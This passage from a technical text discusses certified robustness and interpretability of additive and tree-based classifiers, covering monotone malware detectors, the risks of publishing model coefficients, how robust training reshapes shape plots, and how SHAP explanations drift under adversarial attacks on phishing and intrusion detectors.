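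A detector that also resists removals has to rely on features that the attacker cannot remove. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of their capped model on only the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. It detected significantly less malware than the full model, even without an attack. That version was not monotone, and making it monotone would restrict it further.

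For models with fixed bins, Zhong and colleagues use their ellipsoid to check whether a monotone model can keep training loss within a chosen tolerance. Their method finds the monotone model nearest the ellipsoid's centre. If that model lies inside the ellipsoid, its loss is within the tolerance. However, a monotone component can still be steep, so monotonicity alone does not make a decision robust.

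### Publishing the model

Publishing an additive model's shape plots cannot invalidate a robustness certificate, because the certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the model completely. The plots help attackers change only those decisions that have no certificate.

Hiding the detector's weights may not help much. Demontis and colleagues compared an attacker who knows the weights with one who trains a substitute detector on 30,000 other apps. They list their capped model's performance against both attackers as a limitation. An attacker who knew less, and only imitated how often features appear in harmless apps, did less damage.

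Publishing several near-equal models can also expose the training data. When Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records, an attack that reconstructs the records became more accurate as they released more trees.

Publishing a model's coefficients may help attackers more than readers. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, note that financial regulation could eventually require lenders to share them. In their study of 36 people, skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the results of small logistic models from the coefficients. This is difficult because a logistic model adds up log-odds, while people think in probabilities. For example, with a coefficient of 1.61, raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by five, which increases one applicant's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 63%. An attacker's program doesn't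 need to convert log-odds to probabilities, because it only has to compare changes in the score.

Dervovic and colleagues replace the logistic curve with three straight segments. One unit of the same feature then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, unless the total reaches 100%. Participants were much more accurate with this version. With a cut-off of 50%, both versions change class at a score of zero, so every decision and certificate stays the same. With a cut-off of 30%, the threshold moves from a score of −0.85 to −1.04, so the verifier has to recompute the margins.

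### Does robust training make a model more readable?

Studies of deep image classifiers suggest that robustness and readability can go together. In the review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) reports that training on attacked images often produces features that people find easier to interpret. In other kinds of data, robust features do not match the patterns people recognise in the same way. Cresswell warns that robust training on such data can lead to unexplainable behaviour and less faithful explanations.

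Robust training can also make additive models either easier or harder to read. On handwritten digits, thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 in effect separate dark pixels from light ones, which is easier to understand than a threshold just above zero. But robust training can also hide a real pattern. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct class changes from negative to positive at 0.5. Ordinary training can fit a single step there.

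Now suppose an attacker can move the feature by up to 0.1, and we train the model on the exponential loss under the worst attack. The attacker can move positive examples down to any point above 0.4 and negative examples up to any point below 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the two kinds of example pull the component equally in opposite directions, so its best value there is zero. The best component is negative below 0.4 and positive above 0.6. Its plot therefore shows a wide region of uncertainty where the data contain a sharp boundary. This is a sensible response to the attacker, but the plot would mislead someone using it to learn about the data.

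### Stable decisions with unstable explanations

Even when a certificate guarantees a model's decision, the reasons for that decision can change. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied how explanations change in tree ensembles that detect phishing and network intrusions. They used SHAP to divide the model's output for each prediction among its features, then measured how much these shares changed under attack.

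On phishing data, one attack left the average accuracy of a boosted ensemble at 98%, almost the same as without an attack, while the explanations changed. A different attack, based on random search, reduced average accuracy to 36%, so the ensemble was not robust. The first attack failed to reveal this because it estimates slopes by making tiny changes to the input. The ensemble is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so those changes gave the attack little information.

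The size of the drift in the explanations is also uncertain. Rajhans and Khawarev report stability scores of 0.06 to 0.16 for the boosted ensembles, on a scale where 1 is best. But the score compares the drift at each attack size with the drift at the largest one. If drift grows in proportion to the attack, the score is 0.5 however large the drift is. The low scores mean that most of the drift had already appeared under small attacks, but the total drift could still have been small.

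In an additive model, a verifier can measure the drift exactly. A feature's standard SHAP value is its component's value minus the component's average, so it can change by at most the component's largest rise or fall within the box. In the three-feature model with ε = 0.1, feature 1 contributes 0.9 and can fall to 0.5. If feature 2, which contributes 0.4, can rise to 0.6, it can overtake feature 1 as the main reason for the decision. The margin would then be 1.0, and the decision remains certified throughout the box.

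A developer who needs stable reasons can certify them separately. Feature 1's component remains the largest contribution throughout the box exactly when its lowest value there is above the highest value of every other component. The check needs only the minimum and maximum of each component over the box.
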